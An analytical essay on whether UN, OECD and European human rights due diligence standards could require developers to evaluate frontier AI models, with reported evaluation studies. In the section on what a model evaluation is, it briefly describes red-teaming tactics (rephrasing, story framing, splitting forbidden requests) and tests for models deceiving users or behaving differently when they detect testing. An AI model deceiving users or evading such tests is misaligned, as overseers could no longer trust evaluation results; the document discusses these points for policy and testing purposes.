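# Human rights due diligence laws as a way to require evaluations of frontier AI models

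## What are human rights due diligence and frontier model evaluations?

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and reports harm to human rights connected with its business. The idea comes from a 2011 United Nations standard, and several European countries have since made it compulsory for large companies. It developed around factories, mines and plantations. Frontier model evaluation, which computer scientists and security specialists developed, is the structured testing of the most capable AI models to find out what they can do, what they tend to do, and what a determined user can make them do.

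A company covered by a human rights due diligence law must look for harm that its business may do to people's rights. If the company develops an AI model that could reveal a person's medical history or help someone build a weapon, the law may require it to test the model. That depends on what "due diligence" demands, which is often less definite than the phrase suggests.

### The UN Guiding Principles

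A 2003 UN draft would have placed human rights obligations directly on companies, but it failed. John Ruggie, who became the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights in 2005, took another route. According to Christine Chow's essay for Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, he broke the deadlock by dividing the task between states and companies. The result was the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. They rest on three "pillars": protection by the state, respect by companies, and remedy for people who are harmed.

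States have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including companies. A state may break international law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress harm by a company on its territory, though the harm alone does not put the state in breach. Legislation is one of those steps, and the UN commentary recommends a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures.

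The Principles use a weaker word for companies, "responsibility". Every company, whatever its size or sector, should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm it is involved in, even where national law does not require it to. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants, and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. But the Principles create no new obligations under international law, and legal liability remains largely a matter for national legislation. A company that ignores them violates a widely accepted standard of conduct, but it breaks no law unless a statute also applies.

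The remedy pillar applies to both states and companies. States must give victims access to courts or other effective procedures. Companies should help repair harm they caused or contributed to, and should run their own complaint channels.

### The four steps of due diligence

The phrase "due diligence" is much older than the Principles. Backer and Methven O'Brien, in *The current state and future trajectories of human rights due diligence laws*, define "diligence" as careful attention and "due" as the amount of attention owed in the circumstances. They also report a suggestion that Ruggie chose the phrase deliberately to bring human rights lawyers and business people together. Business people knew due diligence as the checks a buyer makes before paying for a company. Those checks protect the buyer, while human rights due diligence must also cover the risks to people whom the business affects.

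Principle 17 divides the process into assessing, acting, tracking and communicating. Take a European retailer that buys shirts from sewing factories in Bangladesh.

The retailer first assesses who could be harmed and how. It cannot study its hundreds of suppliers equally, so it looks hardest where the risk is greatest, such as sewing work in crowded multi-storey buildings. It consults the workers or, where that is impossible, independent people who know their situation. Suppose it learns that one factory has cracks in its walls, and that shifts run past midnight before large orders. Under the United Nations commentary, companies should make such assessments before a new activity or relationship, before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically after that.

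The retailer's next step depends on its own part in the harm. If its buyers change orders late and refuse to move the delivery date, the retailer contributes to the night shifts and should stop doing so. It is "directly linked" to the cracks through the shirts it sells, though it did not cause them, so it should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the supplier's conduct. It might make new orders conditional on repairs, or share the cost of repairs with other buyers. If nothing works, it should consider leaving, after weighing the effect on the workers. If it cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo, so a possible collapse comes before unpaid overtime.

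Tracking means using figures and feedback from the workers to check whether the repairs took place and the shifts got shorter. Communicating means telling outsiders enough for them to judge whether the response was adequate. If the risk of severe harm is high, the company should report formally.

These steps do not specifically require the retailer to send a structural engineer. The UN commentary describes assessment in general terms, as identifying the people who may be affected, listing the relevant rights and projecting how the activity could harm them. The circumstances, however, can call for an inspection. A sensible retailer that hears about cracks will send an engineer, and a retailer that does not will have trouble defending its assessment afterwards. A model evaluation plays roughly the same role for an AI developer as the engineer's inspection does for the retailer.

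### How the standard became law

France passed the pioneering human rights due diligence law in 2017. It began as a bill that three members of parliament tabled after the Rana Plaza disaster, in which a building housing clothing factories in Dhaka collapsed and killed nearly 1,200 people, according to the French Treasury's summary, *New law on the duty of vigilance of parent companies* (DG Trésor, 2017). The French Parliament's *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) requires very large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must contain a map of risks, regular assessment of subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, an alert mechanism, and a system for monitoring results. A court can order a company to comply and can hold it liable for damage that a proper plan would have prevented. Parliament had also wanted fines,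 but the Constitutional Council struck them out, partly because the law defined the breach in "insufficiently clear and precise terms". The Council objected to the law's open-ended reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and the same objection could apply to penalties for AI developers under a similarly broad law.

In 2016 the German government said it expected companies to follow the UN standard. *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (CSR in Deutschland, 2025), a page on the government's corporate responsibility website, reports that in a 2020 survey fewer than a fifth of companies with more than 500 employees met this expectation. The government concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough. The Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021), known by its German initials LkSG, has applied since 2023.

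Norway's *Transparency Act* came into force in July 2022. Section 4 ties its due diligence duty to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies. In 2011, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added to the Guidelines a human rights chapter modelled on the UN Guiding Principles.

The European Union followed in 2024 with *Directive (EU) 2024/1760*, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). A directive binds member states, which must write its rules into their own law. Article 5 keeps the four UN steps and adds remediation, engagement with the people affected, and a complaints procedure. The directive also covers environmental harm.

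Less than two years later, the EU cut the law back with *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called the Omnibus I Directive. Its stated aim was to reduce burdens on business, and it took effect on 18 March 2026. By Shift's count, it reduced the number of companies covered from over 6,000 to 1,300. It also removed the EU-wide civil liability regime, so victims must rely on national law. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to transpose the directive, according to *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (EAPIL, 2026), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law. Companies will have to comply from 2029.

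The amended text still directs in-depth assessments to wherever harm is most likely and most severe. Companies may favour direct business partners only when the risks are otherwise equal. In October 2025, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, had warned against confining these assessments mainly to direct partners, because the worst abuses usually occur further down the chain.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, plans to introduce a due diligence law. On 4 November 2026 the trade minister, Sarwar (2026), announced in *Responsible Business Conduct* that the government would legislate to make human rights due diligence mandatory, in line with the UN and OECD standards, for companies with turnover above £350 million. No bill exists yet; the government promises one "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Andrea A. (2026), writing for the campaign group The Good Lobby in *The UK plans to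 strengthen corporate accountability*, points out that ministers have not settled who will enforce the general duty or what penalties will apply. The only enforcement power the minister described is withdrawing goods made with forced labour, which would be of little use against a dangerous AI model.

### What a model evaluation is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. The model's abilities come from training on enormous amounts of data, not from code that engineers write line by line, so the developer learns what the model can do largely by trying it out. Evaluations are an organised way of doing this, and they fall into four main kinds.

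Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Testers may ask it how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. In an "uplift" study, one group of volunteers plans a laboratory task with the model's help and another plans it with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. Testers usually want the model at its most capable, with tools attached and its refusals switched off, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge.

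To test how well a model resists misuse, people leave its safeguards on and try to get past them, a practice known as red-teaming. They rephrase a forbidden request, put it in a story or break it into innocent-looking pieces, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes.

A model can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. To measure harmful tendencies, testers give the model a task and an opportunity to cheat, deceive its user or get around a restriction, then count how often it does so. These results are arguably the hardest to interpret, because a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

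Tests for bias and privacy failures are closest to the traditional concerns of human rights law. A tester might submit the same job application under two different names and compare the model's assessments, or try to make the model reproduce personal data it was trained on.

Developers run most evaluations themselves. They get access to the model first and can test it without its safeguards, but they also have a commercial interest in releasing it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models too, as do independent groups such as METR, a US non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks. Outside evaluators generally need the developer's permission to test a model, so the developer can influence which version they see and for how long.

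A test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds none shows only that the testers did not bring one out with the time and skill they had. A law that required only "an evaluation", without setting standards for its quality, would let a developer comply with a poor one.

### Six questions for an evaluation mandate

A law can require a company to consider a harm without requiring it to measure anything. The table lists six questions for distinguishing a requirement to evaluate from a general duty to consider risk.

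| Question | Answer that amounts to a mandate | Answer that leaves a duty to think about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Developers of models above a stated level, so that each can tell whether it is covered | Large companies in general, whatever they make |
| For which harms? | Harms specific enough for someone to design a test, such as help with biological weapons | Any human right, with the company choosing where to look |
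| When? | Before release, and again after defined changes to the model | Regularly, or when circumstances change |
| To what standard? | A described method or minimum effort, which a careless test would not meet | Whatever is appropriate |
| Who checks? | A body that can see the results and repeat the tests | The company, in its own public report |
| What follows a failure? | Penalties for not testing, and limits on release after a bad result | A plan to do better |

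The last question covers both skipped tests and poor results. A law might fine a developer for never running a test but still let it release a model that did badly in one. A full mandate would deal with both.

As a working test, a law mandates evaluations if a regulator could establish that a particular developer had broken it by a particular day by omitting one. The law must at least state clearly who must test, for what and by when, and attach some consequence to failing to do so. The French fines were struck down because the law lacked similar precision. Laws written for AI, such as the EU AI Act, answer several of these questions directly.

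A due diligence law could also be interpreted to require evaluations, if a supervisor or judge decided that a developer could not have adequately assessed its model without testing it. A court might similarly decide that a retailer that knew about cracks in a supplier's factory should have sent an engineer. A decision about a model would normally come after the model was on the market, and possibly after someone had been hurt.

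## Do the UN and OECD standards already call for model evaluations?

The OECD's February 2026 guidance for AI companies covers red-teaming, robustness tests and weapons development, but nearly all of its material on testing is in lists of optional examples. Although the older UN Guiding Principles do not mention AI, they provide a better argument for a duty to evaluate, based on what a company is expected to know before it acts.

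### What a developer should know before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a frontier model next month. Some of its staff suspect the model could help a person with modest training make a pathogen more dangerous, but nobody has checked.

Being small does not excuse a developer, because the United Nations commentary on Principle 14 expects even small companies to take measures that match the severity of their impacts. A developer with a few hundred employees can provide a model to millions of people, so its headcount is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

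Principle 17 also covers potential harm, so due diligence applies even if nobody has been harmed yet. The commentary recommends starting it as early as possible in the development of a new activity. Under Principle 13, a company's "activities" include omissions, so releasing a model without safeguards counts as an activity, just as designing a harmful feature would.

Principle 24 puts the most severe harms first, along with those that delay would make irreparable. An engineered epidemic would kill people, spread widely and be impossible to undo. Bias in a tool that sorts job applications may be far more likely, but Principle 24 does not mention likelihood.

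The last premise of the argument is that a developer cannot look up what its model can do, because nobody wrote the abilities in. By contrast, it can learn how its data labellers live by talking to them, and can find out whether it trained on medical records by searching its data. Indirect evidence of a model's abilities, such as the previous model's results, scores on biology exams and research on similar systems, helps a little. It may be enough for a small model that is much weaker than others people have already tested. But few tested models are as strong as a frontier model, so there is less to compare it with.

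The developer should identify its most severe potential impacts before release, and it can identify this one only by testing. It should therefore test the model, for the same reason that a retailer should send an engineer when it hears of cracks in a factory wall.

The later steps of due diligence also support evaluating models. If the developer trains the model to refuse questions about pathogens, tracking means checking whether it reliably refuses, usually by red-teaming. Under Principle 21, outsiders should be able to judge the developer's response, which they could hardly do without some account of the tests. The principle also protects commercial confidentiality and the safety of the people affected, so the developer could describe its testing methods and conclusions but withhold any dangerous answers the model gave.

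### Where the argument is weak

A developer could arguably meet the Principles without testing for dangerous capabilities if it assumed the model was dangerous, restricted access to vetted laboratories and blocked whole subjects, since the Principles aim at preventing harm. It would still need to test whether those restrictions work, and a developer that wants to sell its model to the general public will rarely want to treat every release as the worst case.

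The method in the UN commentary poses a bigger difficulty. It suits a mine or a factory, where a company can predict on paper how the activity will affect the neighbours. Its stated purpose is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". A general-purpose model has no single setting and might affect anyone who encounters its output. Paper predictions are therefore less reliable, which favours testing, but the developer has thousands of possible tests and no guidance on which to run.

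The Principles also don't say how thorough an assessment must be. Due diligence varies in complexity with the company's size, the risk of severe harm and the nature of its operations, so a more dangerous model calls for a more thorough assessment. But a developer that spent an afternoon asking its model ten questions about viruses could still claim to have assessed it. Principle 18 recommends "internal and/or independent external" human rights expertise, so a developer can rely on its own staff. The commentary does say that the case for independent advice grows with the complexity of the situation, but this refers to responding to a harm, which comes after the assessment.

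The Principles do not expect certainty either, since the commentary on Principle 22 accepts that even a company with the best policies may cause a harm it did not foresee. A developer that tested seriously but missed something would still have met the standard, while one that never tested would find it much harder to rely on that passage.

### When is a user's harm the developer's concern?

In the example, one of the developer's users would release the pathogen. The developer's responsibilities would then depend on its involvement in the harm, as the retailer's did. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should end its own part in it and help repair the damage, while one that is only directly linked to the harm need not provide the remedy. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* illustrates all three kinds of involvement with invented AI companies.

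Company V develops and runs a model that produces text, audio and video. It trains the model partly on private data that users enter when they subscribe or write prompts, without properly telling them, and it fails to stop the model from leaking the data in its answers. Company V alone causes the harm to privacy. An evaluation in which testers try to extract personal data would have exposed the leak.

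Company X makes a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal chat, and flags behaviour such as fatigue or frequent negative remarks about the employer. It sells the system to Company A, which has reportedly paid fines for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. Company A uses the analysis to dismiss people it believes are organising a union. Company X contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked sufficient safeguards and Company A's record was a warning sign.

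In the OECD's variation on this case, a university obtains the same system for a productivity study but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. Company X does not contribute to the harm, because the university had described a harmless use and nothing about the university suggested otherwise.

Company Y is developing software to detect a type of skin cancer. It buys labelled images from Company B, whose workers report mental harm from looking at graphic pictures all day and get no support. Company Y is directly linked to that harm through its purchase. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

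None of these cases involves a stranger who misuses a general-purpose model. The developer would compare itself with Company X in the university's case, because it too offered a useful product to a user who hid his purpose. A critic would reply that the developer left out safeguards and that the misuse was predictable. The OECD's definitions help decide between these views. A company contributes to a harm by facilitating it, but the contribution must be substantial, not minor or trivial.

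Uplift studies measure something very close to this. The developer's help was probably trivial if volunteers with the model plan the dangerous work no better than volunteers with a search engine, but it is hard to call trivial if they do much better. For this kind of harm, a developer may need the evaluation to find out which category it is in, and therefore what its responsibilities are under the standards.

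This gives developers a reason not to test, because a developer that finds a danger can no longer say the misuse was unforeseeable. The OECD's wording makes it harder for a developer that never tested to plead ignorance, because companies should take into account "reasonably foreseeable" misuse as well as misuse they know about. The OECD's examples of a foreseeable impact include cases where there are numerous reports that bad actors have misused similar AI systems. Reports about competitors' models could therefore have warned a developer that skipped its own tests.

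Direct linkage is a weaker basis for covering misuse by individuals. The UN defines business relationships as those with partners, entities in the value chain and other entities directly linked to the company's operations, products or services. A firm that builds an app on the model easily fits this definition, but a private subscriber fits it much less well. The argument for covering misuse by private users therefore has to rest on the developer's contribution to the harm.

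Developers have unusual leverage over their customers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can quickly close an account or change the model. The OECD suggests this kind of pressure, such as restricting updates, support or servers after a sale. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses most of that leverage because anyone can then copy and run the model. Tests before release matter more in that case, since the developer cannot recall the model if a later test goes badly.

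### What UN bodies have said about AI

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its papers on generative AI include a taxonomy of human rights harms and an overview of company practice. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project concluded that thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models, the general models on which other companies build, would provide an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model did not choose the training data and usually cannot examine it, so it inherits any problems the developer missed.

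In 2025 the Human Rights Council received a report on AI and technology companies from the UN human rights office. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the office recommended that companies that develop and implement AI carry out due diligence, provide complaint channels and engage meaningfully with the people affected. It also advised states to require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system.

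The other report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), came from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of independent experts, and drew on more than 75 written submissions. It covers states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it, and deals mainly with "narrow AI", meaning systems for particular tasks. Only one remark, about scope, is directly relevant to frontier developers. The experts note that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. That includes development, so the remark supports the argument for evaluation before release, but the experts did not work out what a developer should do at that stage.

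On 18 June 2026 the human rights office published a further report, on the obligations of states, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It calls for more outside scrutiny than the office's earlier work. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* that the office recommends that states require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use. The office also recommends that supervisors be able to order an independent audit in higher-risk settings. A second CADE article, *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, lists developers among the companies that should face due diligence requirements.

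An independent audit of an AI system can include a model evaluation, and an auditor of a frontier model would have little to examine without one. But the office's examples of risk mostly concern how AI is used, in welfare, policing, migration, border control and the armed forces. The audits would look for discriminatory results, errors, privacy violations and other effects on rights. A pathogen test would fit only under "other effects". The office also addressed the recommendations to governments, as rules to adopt, which suggests it does not think the present standard is enough to produce independent audits.

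GoodCorporation's *AI and human rights due dilligence* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that sells due diligence assessments, argues that technical tests alone cannot establish whether a company respects people's rights. A recruitment tool, for example, may meet every performance target and still disadvantage certain groups. This is right about recruitment tools, and it means that a developer could run excellent evaluations and still fall short of the Principles, but it does not show that a developer could meet the Principles without running evaluations.

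### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD published its AI guidance on 19 February 2026. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises already called for due diligence on harm related to technology, and the new text explains how to carry it out for AI. The OECD sorts companies into three groups, which may overlap.

- Group 1 supplies what AI development needs: data, code, money, chips and computing services. It also includes companies that develop evaluation measures.
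- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, releases and runs AI systems, or adapts existing models. Frontier developers belong here, and those that own data centres or design chips belong to Group 1 as well.
- Group 3 uses AI in its own business, for example a bank that scores loan applications.

Each step in the guidance opens with a recommendation of a sentence or two, followed by lists of "practical examples for implementation". Almost all the references to testing are in these examples, which the OECD says are not a complete checklist and do not all suit every situation.

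| Step | What the OECD recommends | Examples that involve testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | Adopt policies on responsible conduct and build them into the company's oversight and processes | Set thresholds for severity and likelihood that trigger deeper due diligence |
| 2. Identify and assess | Find where the risks are most significant, assess those in increasing depth, and rank them by severity and likelihood | Review test information; test robustness against attackers; consider misuse and risks before release |
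| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce | Stop activities that cause or contribute to harm, and plan to prevent future harm | Red-team the phases of the system's life, "where commensurate with the risk" |
| 4. Track | Track whether the measures are in place and effective | Document test sets, metrics and tools |
| 5. Communicate | Publish relevant information on due diligence, including its findings | Publish details of evaluations, including red-teaming |
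| 6. Remedy | Help restore the people harmed to their earlier position | Use audits of the algorithm by independent panels |

The second step matters most for evaluations. The OECD suggests that a Group 2 company review its information on testing and evaluation, including how it designed the experiments and whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. The company should also try to make sure that its testing tools have been tested. This guidance on the quality of an assessment goes further than the UN's, and the developer with its ten questions about viruses would fall short of it. But the OECD appears to assume in this example that the company already has test information to review, and it gives no plain instruction to start testing to a developer that has run no tests.

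Another example covers robustness, meaning how well a system performs under attack or when conditions change. The company might identify robustness risks through "mathematical guarantees or adversarial robustness testing". Mathematical guarantees are unavailable for most of what a large language model does, so in practice a frontier developer has to rely on testing.

The OECD also mentions risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's full abilities, whatever safeguards the developer had planned for the public version. An evaluation done only in the last week before launch comes too late for that risk. This is a reason to test during development, a point on which the UN commentary is less exact.

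The guidance gives foreseeable misuse more weight than these examples. Misuse appears in a list of examples, but also in the OECD's explanation of its risk-based approach, which says a company "should also take into account" reasonably foreseeable improper use. The guidance treats weapons less firmly. A box on high-risk uses includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among them the ways AI may lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons. The OECD presents the list as uses that other frameworks have identified, citing the EU AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, and does not tell developers to test for them. A developer that followed the guidance would still find weapons on its list of possible risks and, given their severity, would have trouble explaining why it left them out of the in-depth assessment.

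Unlike Principle 24, the OECD guidance lets likelihood affect how companies rank risks. A developer might use this to rank a rare catastrophe below a common nuisance. Under the guidance, though, companies that develop an AI system with both unlikely but very severe risks and likely but milder ones should demonstrate that they consider and monitor both.

Some of the guidance's examples deal with what to do after a bad result. If a company is not confident that it can train a safe model at the planned scale, it could train a smaller or weaker one. It could also release a model in stages as evidence about the risks comes in. Where significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, the OECD considers it important to stop developing and deploying the system until the company can manage the risk. The bar for bringing back a model that is demonstrably capable of harm should be high,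 with extensive testing first that ideally involves outsiders. All this is advice for companies to consider, but a statute that required it would almost fully answer the last of the six questions, on what follows a failure.

The list of things to publish includes details of evaluations, but companies need not disclose information that could endanger their competitive position unless investors need it. A model's capabilities are often a frontier developer's most competitively sensitive information, so this exception could cover much of the evaluation results that outsiders would most like to see.

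The guidance may also create pressure from customers. The OECD describes foundation model developers as possible "control points", meaning a few companies through which many others obtain something they need. A company in Group 3 could concentrate its due diligence on these developers, ask which risks they had assessed and how they had addressed them, and run its own red-teaming where technically feasible. Large buyers could use the guidance to demand evaluation results. Small buyers will have less success, and the OECD concedes that general-purpose AI has so few suppliers that a customer may be unable to leave one.

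### Criticism of the guidance

OECD Watch, which represents civil society organisations at the OECD, campaigned for two years for stronger guidance and said it was disappointed with the result. Its main objection is that the guidance does not list the wide range of harms from AI to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or give detailed examples of them. It also criticises the guidance for not addressing governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. It wanted the OECD to state openly that other AI standards and laws have gaps, especially on remedy and on engagement with affected people. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD made a similar complaint about the missing harms.

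The OECD deliberately left specific harms out of its guidance. It calls this approach "risk-agnostic" and explains that it will keep the guidance from going out of date. That reason has some merit, because the list of worrying AI abilities changes every year. But the approach has a serious drawback for evaluations, because an engineer can design a test for help with making nerve agents, or for bias against applicants with foreign names, but not for "adverse impacts" in general. The guidance therefore lets companies choose the tests they would have to pass.

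More detail would not necessarily have led to tests for dangerous abilities. OECD Watch's list does not mention weapons, which the guidance already covers in its box on high-risk uses. OECD Watch also credits the guidance with covering aspects that many parallel laws miss. The OECD plans to add online examples for particular risks and types of company, and OECD Watch intends to press it to choose leading examples. An example about a frontier developer before a release could fill much of the guidance's gap on evaluations.

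### Complaints to National Contact Points

Each government that adheres to the OECD Guidelines maintains a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. Any person or organisation can complain about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the contact point of a country where the company operates or is based. The contact point offers conciliation or mediation. It must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, as the OECD explains.

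According to TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching note for business and law schools, contact points have assessed and criticised companies' due diligence processes in various cases, and several cases help clarify what risk-based due diligence requires.

If a biosecurity charity learned that a developer had released a frontier model without checking whether it helps with pathogens, the charity could complain to the contact point in the developer's home country that the company had failed to assess a severe potential impact. It could do so before any outbreak, because the Guidelines cover potential harm. The OECD wrote the AI guidance partly to inform decisions of this kind, so the contact point could compare the developer's conduct with the guidance's examples on testing, robustness and misuse. The developer might accept mediation and agree to an evaluation. If it refused, the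 contact point could still conclude that the developer's due diligence fell short and recommend tests before the next release.

The contact point could not fine the developer, inspect the model, or stop a sale. Its statement would be useful mainly as a precedent. If a government office found that adequate due diligence on a frontier model includes testing, a supervisor applying a binding law could cite that finding.

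### Does it matter that the standards are voluntary?

The UN and OECD standards are both voluntary, so a developer can ignore them without breaking any law. The OECD warns companies not to rely on its AI guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance. A regulator could not use either text to show that a developer had broken the law by omitting a test.

The standards still have indirect legal effects. Legislators turn them into binding rules, as in Norway's act and the CSDDD. Governments' guidance on how AI companies should look for harm is also an obvious reference for a supervisor deciding whether a developer looked hard enough, despite the OECD's disclaimer.

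The standards could also matter in a lawsuit. The United Nations commentary on Principle 17 says that appropriate due diligence should help a company answer a legal claim by showing that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement, though it will not automatically clear the company. A claimant could likewise point to a test that published guidance had suggested and the developer had skipped. But the same commentary describes complicity in international crimes as *knowingly* giving practical help that has a substantial effect, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer for a company not to know. Principle 23 counters this reasoning by telling companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate, although it too is only advice.

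Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a panel at which Jhalak Mrignayani Kakkar, of the Centre for Communication Governance, suggested that weak enforcement may have an advantage, because companies may assess themselves more honestly when a bad finding carries no automatic penalty. How much an evaluation reveals depends on the effort of the testers, and a developer that expects a fine for a bad result has a reason to test less thoroughly. But her argument applies only to developers that already test, and does nothing for the public when a developer does not. At the same panel, Google's representative, Alexandria Walden, acknowledged that voluntary approaches may not be enough to spread good practice through the industry.

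### What companies have done without a legal duty

Walden gave one of the more detailed accounts of how a frontier developer connects human rights with its AI work. Google has committed to the UN Guiding Principles and to the principles of the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups that deals mainly with free expression and privacy. Google's board reviews human rights risks. The company's 2018 AI principles are based on those commitments, and its technical teams are supposed to consider effects on rights as they work. Walden named red-teaming as one way Google puts these commitments into practice, and conceded that the company does not do everything perfectly.

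At least one large developer thus describes adversarial testing as part of meeting its human rights commitments, in line with the reading of the Principles above. But her account is a company's description of itself, and she did not say which rights the testers consider, how much they test or what happens when a model does badly. As of June 2025, the Global Network Initiative was exploring how AI and human rights due diligence fit together in its periodic assessments of member companies, which could in time provide an outside check.

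The OECD reports that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, found in 2023 that only 47 of 150 digital companies (31 per cent) had published principles to guide their development and use of AI. Fourteen of the 47 had done so after a coalition of investors began contacting companies in 2022. The benchmark covers technology companies in general, and publishing principles requires much less than carrying out due diligence or evaluating a model.

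Frontier developers tend to do more testing than these numbers suggest, but they usually present it as safety work and publish the results in the technical documents released with new models. The commentary to the UN Principles allows a company to carry out human rights due diligence within its general risk management, as long as it considers risks to people and not only to itself. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone misuse pathogens is arguably doing part of its human rights due diligence already. It would still have to consider the full range of rights, consult people who might be affected and offer a remedy when things go wrong. The OECD finds existing AI risk frameworks least complete on consultation and remedy.

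## Can testing a model reveal risks to human rights?

Testing whether a model helps with pathogens counts as human rights due diligence only if the developer can learn something about people's rights from the result. The UN standard and the laws built on it concern harm to people, but engineers observe what the model produces in a test, where normally nobody gets hurt. Someone has to infer the harm from that output, and some tests support the inference much better than others.

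### Turning severity into scores

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) bases its test on the UN standard's three measures of severity and adds likelihood, as many practitioners do. The evaluator picks a real task in which the model's output could affect a right, designs measures for that task, and then judges what the results mean for the right. The test leaves out one of the severity measures, how hard a harm is to undo, because that depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newspaper with attentive editors will catch a bad headline that another paper would print.

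The researchers tested the method on headlines about a false claim Donald Trump made during a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. They asked five models to write headlines for news articles from 14 outlets across the political spectrum, using 12 versions of the instruction. They then sorted the headlines by whether they called the claim false, only implied that it was false, or left it unchallenged, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets."

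Across all the models, 53.3 per cent of headlines corrected the claim outright, 28.2 per cent corrected it by implication and 18.5 per cent did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8 per cent) and Llama 4 Maverick most often (24.8 per cent). The researchers also counted how often the uncorrected headlines mentioned the group that Trump had targeted, which the error rate does not show. Claude did worst on this measure, with 72.8 per cent of its uncorrected headlines referring to ethnicity, against 51.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

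The researchers treated uncorrected headlines as a risk to the right of access to information. To assess the risk to freedom of thought, they measured whether a model's headline was more partisan than the original. The models significantly strengthened the original's slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent.

Turning these numbers into a rating is the weakest part of the method. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high despite the small percentages, apparently because the models also often added references to ethnicity. Another evaluator with the same numbers might have chosen "low". The study's automatic labels also matched human labels only 79 per cent of the time, so the 11-point gap between Claude and Llama is somewhat uncertain. Still, a company could use the results as evidence in a due diligence assessment, because they identify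 a task, a right, an error rate and a group at particular risk.

### Tests of what models know and say about rights

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reason correctly about human rights law. The pilot covers only the right to water. In one scenario, thousands of poor residents of a fictional settlement depend on communal taps that are often dry, and unsafe water from private boreholes costs several days' wages. The government has given industrial projects priority over pipes for the settlement. The model must identify the kind of failure involved, choose the rule of international law that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

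| Model | All tasks | Naming the failure | Choosing the rule | Ranking the rules | Proposing remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 57.7% | 54.0% and 71.0% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 52.0% and 67.5% | 71.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.8% | 47.3% and 59.5% | 77.4% | 18.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B (a small open model) | 33.9% | 39.4% and 51.9% | 49.4% | 2.5% | 53.1% |

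The ranking scores are low partly because the researchers set a strict pass mark. The remedy scores mean very little because of how their pass mark was chosen. A program compared each answer with reference remedies, and the researchers set its pass mark from two people's ratings of 40 answers. Those two people agreed on which answers were good barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

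Even with better scoring, this benchmark would not measure the harm a model does, because a model could score full marks and still leak medical records. The results matter more for people who use models for human rights work, including companies that let a model draft their due diligence assessments. If the model misses half the violations in a scenario, it will probably miss some in the company's own business.

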